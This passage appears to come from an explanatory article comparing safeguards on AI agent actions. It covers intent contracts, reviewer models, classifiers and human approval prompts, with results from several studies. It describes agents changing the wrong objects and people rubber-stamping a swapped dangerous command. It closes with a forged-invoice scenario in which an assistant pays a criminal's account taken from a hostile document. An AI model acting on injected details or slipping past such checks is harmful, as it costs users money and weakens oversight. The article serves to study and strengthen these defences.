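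They compared contracts with two reviewers that could only approve or refuse a command written by the planner. One saw the user's messages and the command, but not the planner's reasons. The other also saw the planner's goal and quotation. The first reviewer had roughly the same information as auto mode's classifier, but used a different model and instructions, so its error rates aren't those of auto mode.

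The test used 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, many of them ambiguous. With the original wording, contracts and the reviewer without reasons each allowed unauthorized actions in 10 runs. The reviewer with reasons allowed them in only 2, but it left 87 runs incomplete. Many agents had stopped to ask about an obscure term, so the researchers explained that term and ran the test again:

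| Who checked the planner | Runs completed safely, of 96 | Runs that changed a wrong object | Wrong changes as a share of runs that changed anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 21 | 14 | 40% |
| Reviewer without reasons | 32 | 25 | 43% |
| Reviewer with reasons | 19 | 18 | 49% |
| Model writing calls from contracts | 35 | 29 | 45% |

The last column shows that the checks made little difference to how often an action was wrong, although they changed how often agents acted. All the errors came from requests that referred to a range of objects, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The planner quoted the user accurately but chose the wrong jobs. The small model couldn't look up who owned the jobs, so it couldn't spot the mistake. Telling it to decline when unsure made almost no difference, with 30 wrong runs instead of 29.

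It would help if users named the objects they want changed. In this test, no agent changed the wrong object when the request gave an exact identifier. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) likewise reports that permission checks improve when the user's authorization has explicit limits.

Contracts did have two advantages. When the planner added work the user hadn't requested, the small model could leave out the extra part and do the rest. It completed the user's task in 27 of 30 such runs, compared with 16 of 30 for the reviewer with reasons, which had to refuse the whole command. Every object that changed was also named in a contract logged beforehand, so an auditor could find mistakes by reading the contracts. But with the original wording, a typical run took 179 seconds, compared with 25 for the planner alone. Wang and colleagues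 tested one pair of models on cooperative planners, so the results don't show what would happen if a planner tried to mislead the small model.

### What a person has to see

An agent can ask the manager to approve a call, but the approval is evidence that the call is what the manager wants only if the manager would have refused one that wasn't.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the classifier is very large, even considering that the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own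 projects, and that Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifier does better.

A rough calculation shows that such an approval is weak evidence that a call is harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose people approve harmless calls at that rate and, like the testers, approve 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a call is harmless by 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12. If the odds were ten to one before the manager clicked "yes", they are about eleven to one afterwards.

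People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because of a safety concern, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

For an approval to count as evidence, the prompt has to show the manager something that would look different if the call were wrong. For a payment, this includes:

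- the payee and the exact amount;
- where the account number came from;
- how the payment differs from earlier ones to the same supplier;
- whether anyone can reverse it.

The approval must then apply to that exact call. *Bounded Agents* uses a single-use approval token that contains a hash of the action, its target and its arguments, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and make another. To limit prompts, it requires a token only when a weighted score for irreversibility, potential damage and sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Ameur and colleagues compute a hash when IntentFlow approves a call and again just before the tool runs, and refuse the call if the hashes differ.

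Claims about confirmation often assume an ideal user. In one test, IntentFlow could not identify many of the web addresses that agents wanted to query, and it completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks. Asking the user in unclear cases raised this to 28 without letting any attack through. But the researchers didn't test real users; they assumed that the user always answered correctly. Of their 50 tests with wrong values from trusted sources, 40 ended with a question to the user. If users caught mistakes at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 35 of those 40. A better prompt would probably reduce that number.

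### The forged invoice

Suppose the grant allows one payment of up to 1,200 euros to any account, and the assistant copies the criminal's account number from the forged invoice.

A source check refuses the payment, because the number appears only in the invoice. The assistant can then look up Acme's account in the supplier records and pay the right company. But the check fails if the manager pastes the invoice into the request. *AGENTCAP* treats the user's instruction as trusted, and IntentFlow accepts a recipient that appears in the request, even if a hostile document contains it too. The check also depends on the supplier record being correct.

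The session intent in *Bounded Agents* would probably allow the payment, because the task includes paying an invoice. The manager could list Acme's account as the only permitted target, but would need to know the account number in advance, and in that case the grant could have named it.

A classifier given only the manager's message and the call can't determine whether the account number came from the invoice or the supplier record. If it refuses every number the manager didn't write, it will also block the genuine payment. An intent contract would quote "pay Acme's March invoice" accurately but name the criminal's account. The small model couldn't check whose account it was, so it would probably write the payment.

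*ToolFence* gives its judging model better evidence by labeling each argument with where software found it. The model would then be told that the account number came from a file. But the model's instructions are to accept a value from a tool if the user explicitly asked the agent to get that kind of value from that tool. "Pay Acme's March invoice" isn't quite an explicit request to take the account number from the invoice, but a model could easily read it as one.

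Asking the manager would help only if the prompt warned that the account number came from the invoice and differs from the one used in February. The software could give that warning only if it had tracked the number's source and kept a record of earlier payments. The manager could then call Acme on a phone number obtained before the invoice arrived. If Acme really has changed banks, the call would confirm the new account, which a source check would wrongly refuse.
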